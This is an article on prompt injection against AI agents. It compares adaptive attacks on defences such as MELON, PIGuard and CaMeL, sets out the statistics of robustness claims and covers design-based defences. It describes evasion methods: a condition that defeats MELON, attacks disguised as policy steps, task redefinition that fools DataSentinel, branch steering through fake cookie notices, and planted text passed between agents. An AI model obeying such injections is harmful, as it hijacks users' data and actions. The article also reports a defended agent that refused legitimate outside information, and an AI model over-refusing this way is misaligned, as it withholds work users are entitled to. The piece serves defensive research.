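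| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | Genetic | 96% |
| ProtectAI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Genetic | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Genetic | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Tests whether text hijacks a second model | Reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | Genetic | 76–95% |

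Some of these defences had looked strong in static tests. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

The attacks that beat the detectors often looked harmless. One presented deleting a file as a logging step that company policy required after a calendar change. A detector strict enough to flag that would also flag a lot of ordinary office email. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either, though Nasr and colleagues think detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

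DataSentinel missed at most 1% of Neural Exec attacks in its original static test. The new attack got past it by redefining the user's task, so that a model asked to judge a text's sentiment instead classified the text as spam or not spam. Those two tasks are similar, and the team tested only this pair, in both directions. Making an agent forward an invoice would change the task more and may be harder to hide from the detector.

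MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the outside text. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, because their search happened to find attacks that worked only in the original run. When attackers had full knowledge of the defence, their search soon added a condition telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instructions, which raised the success rate to 95%.

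### Fresh searches and reused carriers

The study shows that an attacker with enough resources can usually find an attack that works, which puts F, the effort of a fixed attack, within reach, but it didn't test how often one of these attacks would survive a change of goal. In several of the published examples, the goal is part of the wording. The attack on Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, names the attacker's tool calls and presents them as steps the agent must complete before it can do what the user asked, so someone with another goal would have to rewrite much of it.

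Parts of these attacks do look reusable, though. The condition that defeats MELON doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, so it could go into almost any injection. Most of the reinforcement learning attacks on models trained to resist injections posed as system-level instructions, which is also a general trick. The prompt-based defences made no measurable difference to which types of attack succeeded, so an attacker could probably reuse a carrier that works on an undefended agent against one with such a defence.

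Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample resources. They argue that a defence which falls to a day of computing on a cluster of GPUs isn't really secure, and that a test should measure the defence rather than the attacker's lack of resources. This is the right standard for someone guarding a valuable secret. For an email provider facing mass attacks, however, the effort each attack takes matters a great deal. A defence that raises M, the effort of finding a reusable carrier, from ten minutes to a day could be worthwhile if the provider blocks each new carrier within hours. To judge whether it is, the provider needs to know the attacker's effort as well as the success rate.

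In the tests of detectors, the genetic search also received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a criminal might not have. With less feedback, participants in the competition still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a subset of cases attempted by both the participants and the genetic search, the participants together broke 100% and the search broke 69%. Hundreds of people have an advantage over one algorithm, but a widely used agent will also face hundreds of people.

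### A retest on small agents

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) retested seven of the same defences on two small open models. Its static test used five families of stock templates on 420 AgentDojo cases. Its adaptive test used six automated methods on 40 cases, including TAP, PISmith and a genetic search with Nasr and colleagues' default settings. The table shows average attack success rates on Qwen3-4B. The last row shows the paper's own defence, RETA.

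| Defence | Stock templates | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

On the undefended model, the adaptive attacks did no better than the templates, even though He and colleagues had picked the 40 cases because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. The adaptive attacks did much better than the templates only against certain defences, mostly the ones that had looked best in the static test. PIGuard stopped nearly all the template attacks, but against the adaptive ones it was no better than having no defence.

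Prompt Sandwiching, which is not designed to recognise attacks, cut both rates by about half. This fits the idea that PIGuard and PromptGuard had mostly learned what known carriers look like. MELON is an exception, since it monitors the agent's behaviour and still did much worse against adaptive attacks.

None of the numbers in the right-hand column should count as a safe level. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 12.5% of the time here and 96% in the 2025 study. Smaller search budgets may explain some of the gap. The small model's limited ability may also have lowered the success rate, since the undefended Qwen3-4B completed only 62% of the user tasks when not under attack.

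Under RETA, the agent writes down before each action whether anything it has just read is an attempt to redirect it, and whether the action follows from the user's request alone. The aim is to avoid relying on recognising carriers. RETA's training resembles that of PIPETTE, which came from researchers at the same universities. An attacking model practises on the undefended agent, with an extra reward for new strategies, and the agent then trains on the resulting attacks. The agent earns rewards for ignoring the attacker's goal, finishing the user's task and reasoning properly about each action.

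The variety of attacks in the training data seems to matter a lot. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained a defender on data that included attacks from RL-Hammer, an automated attacker without the extra reward. These attacks clustered around two familiar templates. After training, attacks from a template family the defender had not seen succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. The team also tested three versions of RETA against the genetic search. The search succeeded 50% of the time against the version trained only on stock templates, 17.5% against the version trained on the varied attacks, and 7.5% against the full method with reasoning.

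RETA's average of 2.9% comes from seven successful attacks in 240 attempts, and the genetic search's 7.5% comes from three in 40. With so few cases, the true rate for the genetic search could plausibly be as high as 18%. All six attack methods are general-purpose, and an attack aimed at RETA's own check might do better, for example by making the harmful step look like part of the user's request, which worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' experiments.

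The agent also sometimes wrote that a text was untrusted and then made the harmful tool call anyway. At other times it was too suspicious and refused to use information from outside texts, even when the user's task required it. This is partly why it completed 55.8% of user tasks under adaptive attack, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign.

### Hundreds of payloads, a handful of carriers

AgentDojo's structure explains how a defence can score 2% in one test and 96% in another. Hofer and colleagues report that the benchmark now has over 900 pairs of user task and attacker goal. To add an attack, a researcher writes a function (the carrier) that takes a goal (the payload) and returns the text to plant. The researcher can therefore use one stock template for every pair, so the payload and the surroundings change hundreds of times while the carrier stays almost the same.

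Debenedetti and colleagues ran their own main comparison this way, testing ten models with a single template that tells the agent it must do an important extra task before the user's. They then compared four templates on GPT-4o only. The wording made a large difference, and choosing the best of the four for each pair raised the success rate by about another ten points.

One wrong name in a carrier can roughly halve its success rate. The main template addresses the model by name and claims to come from a named user. On GPT-4o, it succeeded 47.7% of the time with both names right and 45.8% with neutral phrases instead of names. Getting the user's name wrong cut success to 23.2%, and getting the model's name wrong cut it to 23.7%. He et al. saw a wider spread across 11 template families on their undefended small model, from about 6% for the weakest to 46% for the strongest. A researcher who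 tested only the weakest family would have thought the undefended model fairly safe.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, and that AgentDojo was not meant to be a static benchmark. They also predicted that Prompt Sandwiching would probably fail against adaptive attacks, and the 2025 study found that it did. The fault therefore lies less in AgentDojo than in the habit of running only its built-in templates and reporting the result as robustness.

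### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose a developer tries one template on 900 task pairs and the agent resists every time. If the template's true success rate were p, and the n attempts were independent, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}\ \text{ for large } n$$

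With n = 900, the bound is 0.33%. That is a strong result for this template in situations like those in the benchmark, but it provides almost no evidence about other templates, because the developer has tried only one. The table applies the same formula to different things a test can vary. The numbers of user tasks and goals are from AgentDojo's first version.

| What the test varied, with no successes | Number | Share that could still succeed |
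|---|---|---|
| Task pairs, for one template | 900 | 0.33% |
| User tasks | 97 | 3.0% |
| Attacker goals | 27 | 10.5% |
| Templates | 10 | 26% |
| Templates | 4 | 53% |
| Templates | 1 | 95% |

Even the 0.33% is somewhat optimistic, because the pairs reuse the same tasks and goals and so aren't independent. If a template's success depended entirely on the goal, 27 goals would provide only 27 pieces of evidence, however many user tasks they were paired with, and the bound for new goals would be 10.5%.

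Even if ten templates all fail, a quarter of all possible templates could still work. To bring the upper bound on that share below 5%, a developer needs to test 59 templates without a single success, and to bring it below 1%, 299. Few benchmarks have that many distinct templates. Rewording one template 59 times wouldn't help much, since the versions would tend to fail together.

These calculations also assume that the developer picks templates at random from all those an attacker might use. In practice, stock templates are the best-known ones, and developers may have trained their models on them. Attackers don't pick at random either. If 5% of templates work, an attacker who tries 100 independent templates has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that works. A developer could therefore establish a 5% bound and still have an agent that an ordinary search would break.

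### Two agents with the same success rate

An average success rate can hide how the successes are distributed. For example, every attack on agent A might have an independent 1% chance of success, whatever the carrier, while on agent B one carrier in 100 might always work and the other 99 never work. A test that tries a large number of random carriers once each would measure a success rate of about 1% for both agents.

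An attacker who sends 1,000 messages to users of agent A can expect about ten successes. Practice doesn't help, because no carrier is better than another. Against agent B, the attacker can first test carriers on a private copy of the agent. Finding the one that works takes about 100 tries on average, and all of the next 1,000 messages then succeed. Agent B therefore has about 100 times as many victims as agent A, although both have the same 1% attack success rate.

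Defenders can make agent B completely safe by identifying and blocking the working carrier, at least until the attacker finds another, but on agent A they have nothing in particular to block.

A typical benchmark would probably miss the danger in agent B. Suppose a developer tries ten random carriers on 90 task pairs each, for 900 attempts. There is a 90% chance that none of the ten works, and the measured success rate is then zero. If at least one works, the measured rate is 10% or more, so the test never gives the true figure of 1%. The same test on agent A would find about nine successes and almost never zero, so agent B would usually look safer.

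Real agents fall between these extremes. Hofer and colleagues' reusable carriers sometimes worked on GPT-5, but never in the Travel setting. An attacker who knew only the average success rate wouldn't have known that the carriers were useless there, nor would a travel agency have known that it had less to worry about.

### What a robustness claim should report

A test can tell whether a defence has learned carriers or payloads only if it changes them one at a time. A developer who built a defence from some known attacks could divide the test into four parts:

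| | Goals from the training data | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers from the training data | How well the defence handles familiar attacks | Whether retargeting a known carrier defeats it |
| New carriers | Whether a new carrier defeats it with a familiar goal | How well it handles attacks that are new in both parts |

A filter that responds to payloads should do well in the left-hand column and badly in the right, while one that responds to known carriers should do well in the top row and badly in the bottom. A single score for "unseen attacks" can't be used to distinguish the two. He and colleagues came closer than most to separating them by testing RETA on template families and settings that it had not trained on. But they changed both at once, so a poor score could have had either cause.

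The same applies to user tasks and models. A complete claim about robustness would cover these points:

- Payloads, carriers, user tasks and models, each with some examples kept out of training and tested separately. The number of distinct carriers matters more than the number of strings.
- The success rate for each carrier, including the best one. An attacker will reuse the best carrier, and the average describes someone who never learns.
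- The number of attempts allowed, and whether an attempt means repeating the same text or trying a new one.
- What the attacker knew and could see, including any details of the defence.
- The attacker's budget, in queries, hours and skill. A standard GCG run makes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short suffix. If a language model wrote the attacks, the claim should name it, because a stronger one can find much better carriers.
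- How many user tasks the agent completed, with and without attacks, since an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked.
- Which safeguards were switched on. In the graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported, extra safeguards lowered the success rate by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Such a report would take more work than reporting a single percentage, and publishing the best carrier would help attackers. A developer could publish each carrier's success rate under a code name and give the carrier's text only to trusted testers. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues point out, no experiment can prove that a defence is robust, only that serious attempts to break it failed.

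### The numbers in recent system cards

Developers increasingly include prompt injection results in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents listed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 is a useful case because its results have circulated widely.

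The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from that card that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, and its headline suggested that the model may have solved the problem. By the earlier formula, 129 failed attacks put the upper bound at 2.3% for scenarios and attacks like those in the test. To calculate a bound for other carriers, a reader would need to know how many different carriers the 129 scenarios used. The bound would still be 2.3% if each scenario had its own carrier, but 45% if they shared five.

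The same card reports Opus 5's results on the benchmark that Gray Swan helped to build, which has many stored attacks and few scenarios, the reverse of AgentDojo. That makes it a much better test of carriers, and the results include the number of attempts the attacker had. Successes also appear to cluster, since success rates rise less over repeated attempts than they would if attempts were independent. For Opus 5, a 0.2% success rate for one attempt would grow to about 3.0% within 15 independent attempts, but Schneier quotes 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% would grow to 38%, compared with a reported 20.0%.

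Successes must therefore be concentrated in some of the cases. If most occur in a few scenarios, the remedy may be to restrict what the agent can do in those scenarios. If most come from a few carriers, reuse is more dangerous but also easier to block. The two percentages are consistent with either explanation, and results for each carrier would show which is correct.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. In OpenAI's indirect tests, where agents encountered planted text, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives GPT-6 Sol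 a robustness score of 97.13%, so 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. That looks like a modest improvement, if the two tests are similar enough to compare.

A trained attacker is a harder test than a set of stock templates because it can look for weaknesses nobody has written down. But He and colleagues' pilot experiment shows why the number of different carriers matters here too. A rate of 2.87% could come from one carrier that works well in a few environments or from hundreds that rarely work. OpenAI could probably train the model to resist a single carrier fairly quickly, while hundreds of weak ones would be harder to train against but less useful to a criminal. If OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, a low score may partly reflect exposure to the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce. Testing the models against an attacker trained differently would help check for this.

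TechRepublic also notes that these percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that, in the company's alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and this applies equally to prompt injection.

An outside test of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon shows how much a result of zero successful attacks can depend on which attacks are tried. The security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one with any successful attacks on that model. *FrontierBreach* gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and bases its attacks on real ones the company has found. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses and may not know of every other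 benchmark. If it is right, though, every earlier test of Gemini 4 Carbon would have reported zero while a working attack existed. Anyone claiming robustness from one of those tests would have needed to state which carriers the claim covered.

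## Defences that do not depend on recognising the attack

A developer who can't test every carrier can assume that one will eventually work, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on a model to recognise or resist an attack. Other defences put the limits in ordinary software, which applies the same rules however an attacker words a message. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes the best-known example, CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning".

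### A plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL starts from an idea in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which splits an assistant into two language models. A privileged model can use tools but receives only the user's request, while a quarantined model without tools reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL adds a short program and a custom interpreter to run it. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request, in a restricted version of Python, before the agent has read any outside text. When a step involves untrusted text, the quarantined model reads the text and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees. The interpreter also records where each variable's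 contents came from and who may read them, and checks this record against a set of rules before making a tool call.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's unread mail. The program might be:

```
mail    = get_unread_mail()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", mail)
show_to_user(summary)
```

One of the messages is the attacker's delivery notice, which carries a payload instructing the assistant to forward the latest invoice. Even if the carrier works and the quarantined model tries to follow the instruction, that model can only return text, and the program has no step that sends mail. If the attacker swaps in a payload to delete a calendar entry, the attack fails at the same point, because the program has no step that deletes anything.

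The attacker has a better chance when the user's own request involves sending something. Suppose the user wants the invoice to go to an accountant whose address is in a recent email:

```
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", email)
invoice = get_latest_invoice()
send_mail(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

The payload now only has to make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's original design would have sent the invoice to that address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an email. If a rule allows mail only to trusted recipients, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

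The fixed program gives the agent control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted text cannot add new actions. The rules protect the data that goes into the actions already planned. Neither protection depends on the wording of the attack, so a better carrier does not help the attacker in these two examples.

### What CaMeL blocks, and what it costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". In later tests it also blocked attacks well, but with a large loss of usefulness.

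In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models against an attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds, knowing only how often each one had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked attacks on a GPT-5.1 agent nearly as well as the paper's own system, Argus, but left the agent considerably less useful than Argus did. Argus enforces its rules in the operating system, where it can observe an agent's actions whatever the injected text contains.

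CaMeL fails some tasks because its privileged model plans without seeing tool results. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add a description of every tool's output format so that the model could write code to handle those results. Most of the remaining failures happened when a tool result showed that the task needed another step. A CaMeL agent can't add that step, as an ordinary agent would, because it can only follow its program.

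CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planning should reduce the loss further, but it can't help when a task's next step depends on something nobody could have predicted.

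A convincing test of a filter needs many different carriers, but the number matters less for CaMeL because it writes its program before the agent reads any of them. Someone testing CaMeL should instead look for gaps in its rules and bugs in its interpreter.

Garby and colleagues found two such weaknesses, which Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss. First, the interpreter can miss an indirect dependency. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the interpreter may treat "no" as trusted, even though the variable's value depends on the email. Second, CaMeL retries failed programs, which can leak information because each failure may reveal something about the data that caused it.

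### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each has its own CaMeL protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a request to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

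The attacker barely needs a carrier here, because the agents turn the planted text into a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with two or more agents and a tool that returns untrusted data will allow this for at least one user request.

The multi-CaMeL defence gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool result. The table shows attack success rates on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each model in each set-up.

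| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents crossed from one agent to another in this way. On AssetOpsBench, the extra protection reduced the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

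Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all of these tests without any rules on data, so the fixed programs were the only defence. They were enough against attacks that try to add an extra action. An attack that only changes the recipient of a planned payment might have succeeded.

### A check on the output

A much simpler defence checks the model's output before anyone receives it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and used the replies to improve its next attempts. The chatbot and the attacker both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

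The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. Telling the model never to reveal the secrets failed after 49 rounds. Security rules at both the start and end of the prompt lasted longest of the single defences that relied on the model, but failed after 277 rounds. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language model failed after 39. The two configurations with an output check leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The check was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt.

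This is a narrow task. The attacker typed directly to the chatbot, so there was no planted content, and each attack was a single message. The developer also knew the exact secrets in advance, whereas the developer of an email assistant can't list every sentence that would be harmful to send.

The zero also partly reflects how the test counted leaks. Deep and colleagues searched replies for the same kind of exact text that the check blocked. As they acknowledge, a secret that was encoded or spelt out letter by letter could have passed the check without being counted. Their company, Swept AI, sells this kind of testing.

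The layered defences did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. With every defence on except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, and the worst leak scored 0.10. Each secret would have added 0.30 to the score, so no attack obtained a recognisable secret.

An output check works the same way for every carrier, but a new payload may defeat it. An attacker with a working carrier only has to add a request to disguise the secret. CaMeL resists this better because its interpreter tracks where data came from instead of what it looks like. If the quarantined model translates or encodes an invoice, the result keeps the invoice's restrictions.

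### Payloads that only change an answer

CaMeL does not protect the content of a summary. In the first example, a payload could make the quarantined model leave out an urgent message from the bank. The program would run as planned, and the user would receive a misleading summary with no sign that anything was wrong.

False information can also change what the agent does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for many possible situations. A typical program had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo. An attacker who makes the quarantined model misreport what is on the screen can choose which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.

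In their demonstration, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The program included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. Many web-browsing programs need such a step, so an attacker can use the same trick against many user tasks. Versions of the attack got past both defences they tried: comparing the screenshot with the page's code, and asking a second model to check the result.

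Branch steering is still much weaker than an ordinary injection. Once an unprotected agent opens the attacker's site, the attacker can use the site to give it any new instructions, as Aichberger and colleagues proposed for their image patches. A CaMeL agent's privileged model never reads the site, so the attacker can only exploit steps already in the program. The danger depends on those steps, since typing a password into the wrong site would be serious but reading the wrong hotel review might not be.

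The agent completed fewer tasks with the protection in place. Of 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without it, the protected agent completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The 57% figure applies only if someone can recognise which attempt succeeded.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some users want an agent to take instructions from a document. A tenant might ask an assistant to read a landlord's notice and do what it requires. No fixed program can list the actions in advance, because the request doesn't name them.

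Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, around tasks in which the agent's next step depends on something it has read. It covers five kinds:

- choosing a tool
- filling in a detail, such as an account number
- taking one of two branches
- calculating something, such as the lowest price
- following instructions in a source the user has named

They judged that 34 of 41 published defences, including CaMeL, could not support such tasks. This seems too harsh on CaMeL for some of the tasks. Its program can contain an if-statement or get an account number from the quarantined model, as long as the user's request makes the need for it clear. The difficulty is with tasks that require following a document's instructions.

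Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini, though not CaMeL. Two of them, MELON and a rule-based system called Progent, almost eliminated attacks that switched to a forbidden tool or abused the user's permission to follow a document. But the two defences did little against attacks that changed a detail, a branch or a calculation, because the resulting tool call looked legitimate. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of the tasks when there was no attack.

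Existing benchmarks may hide this drawback. In the parts of AgentDojo that Ma and colleagues used, only 4 of 57 user tasks let outside text determine the agent's actions. Those tasks were also the most vulnerable, with a stock attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeding 87.5% of the time, compared with 43.3% on tasks where the user had specified everything.

*AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended work, has 12 such tasks out of 60. Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL completed no user tasks there with any model, and that no attacks succeeded. They note that CaMeL would need extensive rules written for each AgentDyn setting, so the result may reflect missing rules as well as the limits of fixed programs.

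Some related designs, such as Microsoft's Fides, let the agent plan as it goes. Fides chooses one action at a time and hides untrusted results from the planning model. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that gives the planning model short summaries of tool outputs and replaces each protected document with a reference number. The model can propose any action, but only a separate program can carry it out, after checking the exact request against the rules. Changing the recipient after approval cancels the approval. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, 4 of 629 attacks succeeded (0.64%). Without attacks, the agent completed 60.8% of user tasks, compared with 70.1% for an undefended agent. The summaries let some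 untrusted text reach the planning model, so a carrier might still influence it. The final check then has to catch the harmful action, and it will fail to do so if the rules allow too much.

### The work of writing rules

Someone has to decide which actions are safe, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens users. When a rule can't settle a case, the software can ask the user, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking. Willison calls this prospect worrying even for people with long experience of security.

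Good rules are hard to write because an attack can look like a legitimate request. Ma and colleagues' attacker disguised its request as payment details on a bill that the user wanted paid, a trick that had also worked on GPT-5. A rule that blocks account numbers from untrusted files would stop the theft but also block honest bills. A list of approved payees would let the user pay the electricity company but not a new plumber, whose account number the user would have to check some other way.

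Rules are harder still to write when one tool can do almost anything. Foerster and colleagues point out that a call to send an email has a clear meaning, whereas a click at a certain point on the screen might log in or delete a file. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, tested a simplified version of CaMeL that checked shell commands against limits based on the user's request. This version did not measurably reduce attack success, while a model trained to resist injections did. The result applies only to this adaptation, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, but it shows that following CaMeL's general idea doesn't guarantee the same protection.

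Narrower rules can preserve more of an agent's usefulness. ROPE, a later system that shares several authors with AutoDojo, leaves the agent free to plan and checks only sensitive details, such as a payment's recipient. It blocks the action if such a detail came from untrusted content rather than the user. In AutoDojo's tests, ROPE lowered the share of completed AgentDojo tasks by at most seven percentage points. On AgentDyn, it was the only defence that gave strong protection without a large loss of usefulness. But ROPE's developers chose the comparison, and someone still has to mark which details are sensitive.

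### Blocking goals instead of carriers

The attacker in the earlier example has 20 carriers and 50 payloads, which combine into 1,000 working strings. Suppose a filter recognises 19 of the carriers, while a set of rules makes the goals of 45 payloads impossible.

| Defence | Strings that still work | Goals the attacker can still reach | Goals after finding ten new carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks 19 carriers | 50 | 50 | 50 |
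| Rules that block 45 goals | 100 | 5 | 5 |

A benchmark that tried all 1,000 strings would report an attack success rate of 5% against the filter and 10% against the rules, so the filter would look better. But the attacker can still achieve every goal against the filter by using the one carrier that gets through. Under the rules, the 45 blocked goals stay blocked even if the attacker invents new carriers, unless the attacker finds a bug in the software.

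How useful this is depends on which five goals remain. If they include sending money to any account that appears on a bill, the rules do not cover the case that matters most to a bank's customers. If the remaining goals only affect the wording of a summary, the provider could add a filter for suspicious messages and link each summary to the original emails. The filter would miss some attacks, but a user who opened the inbox could still find the message from the bank.
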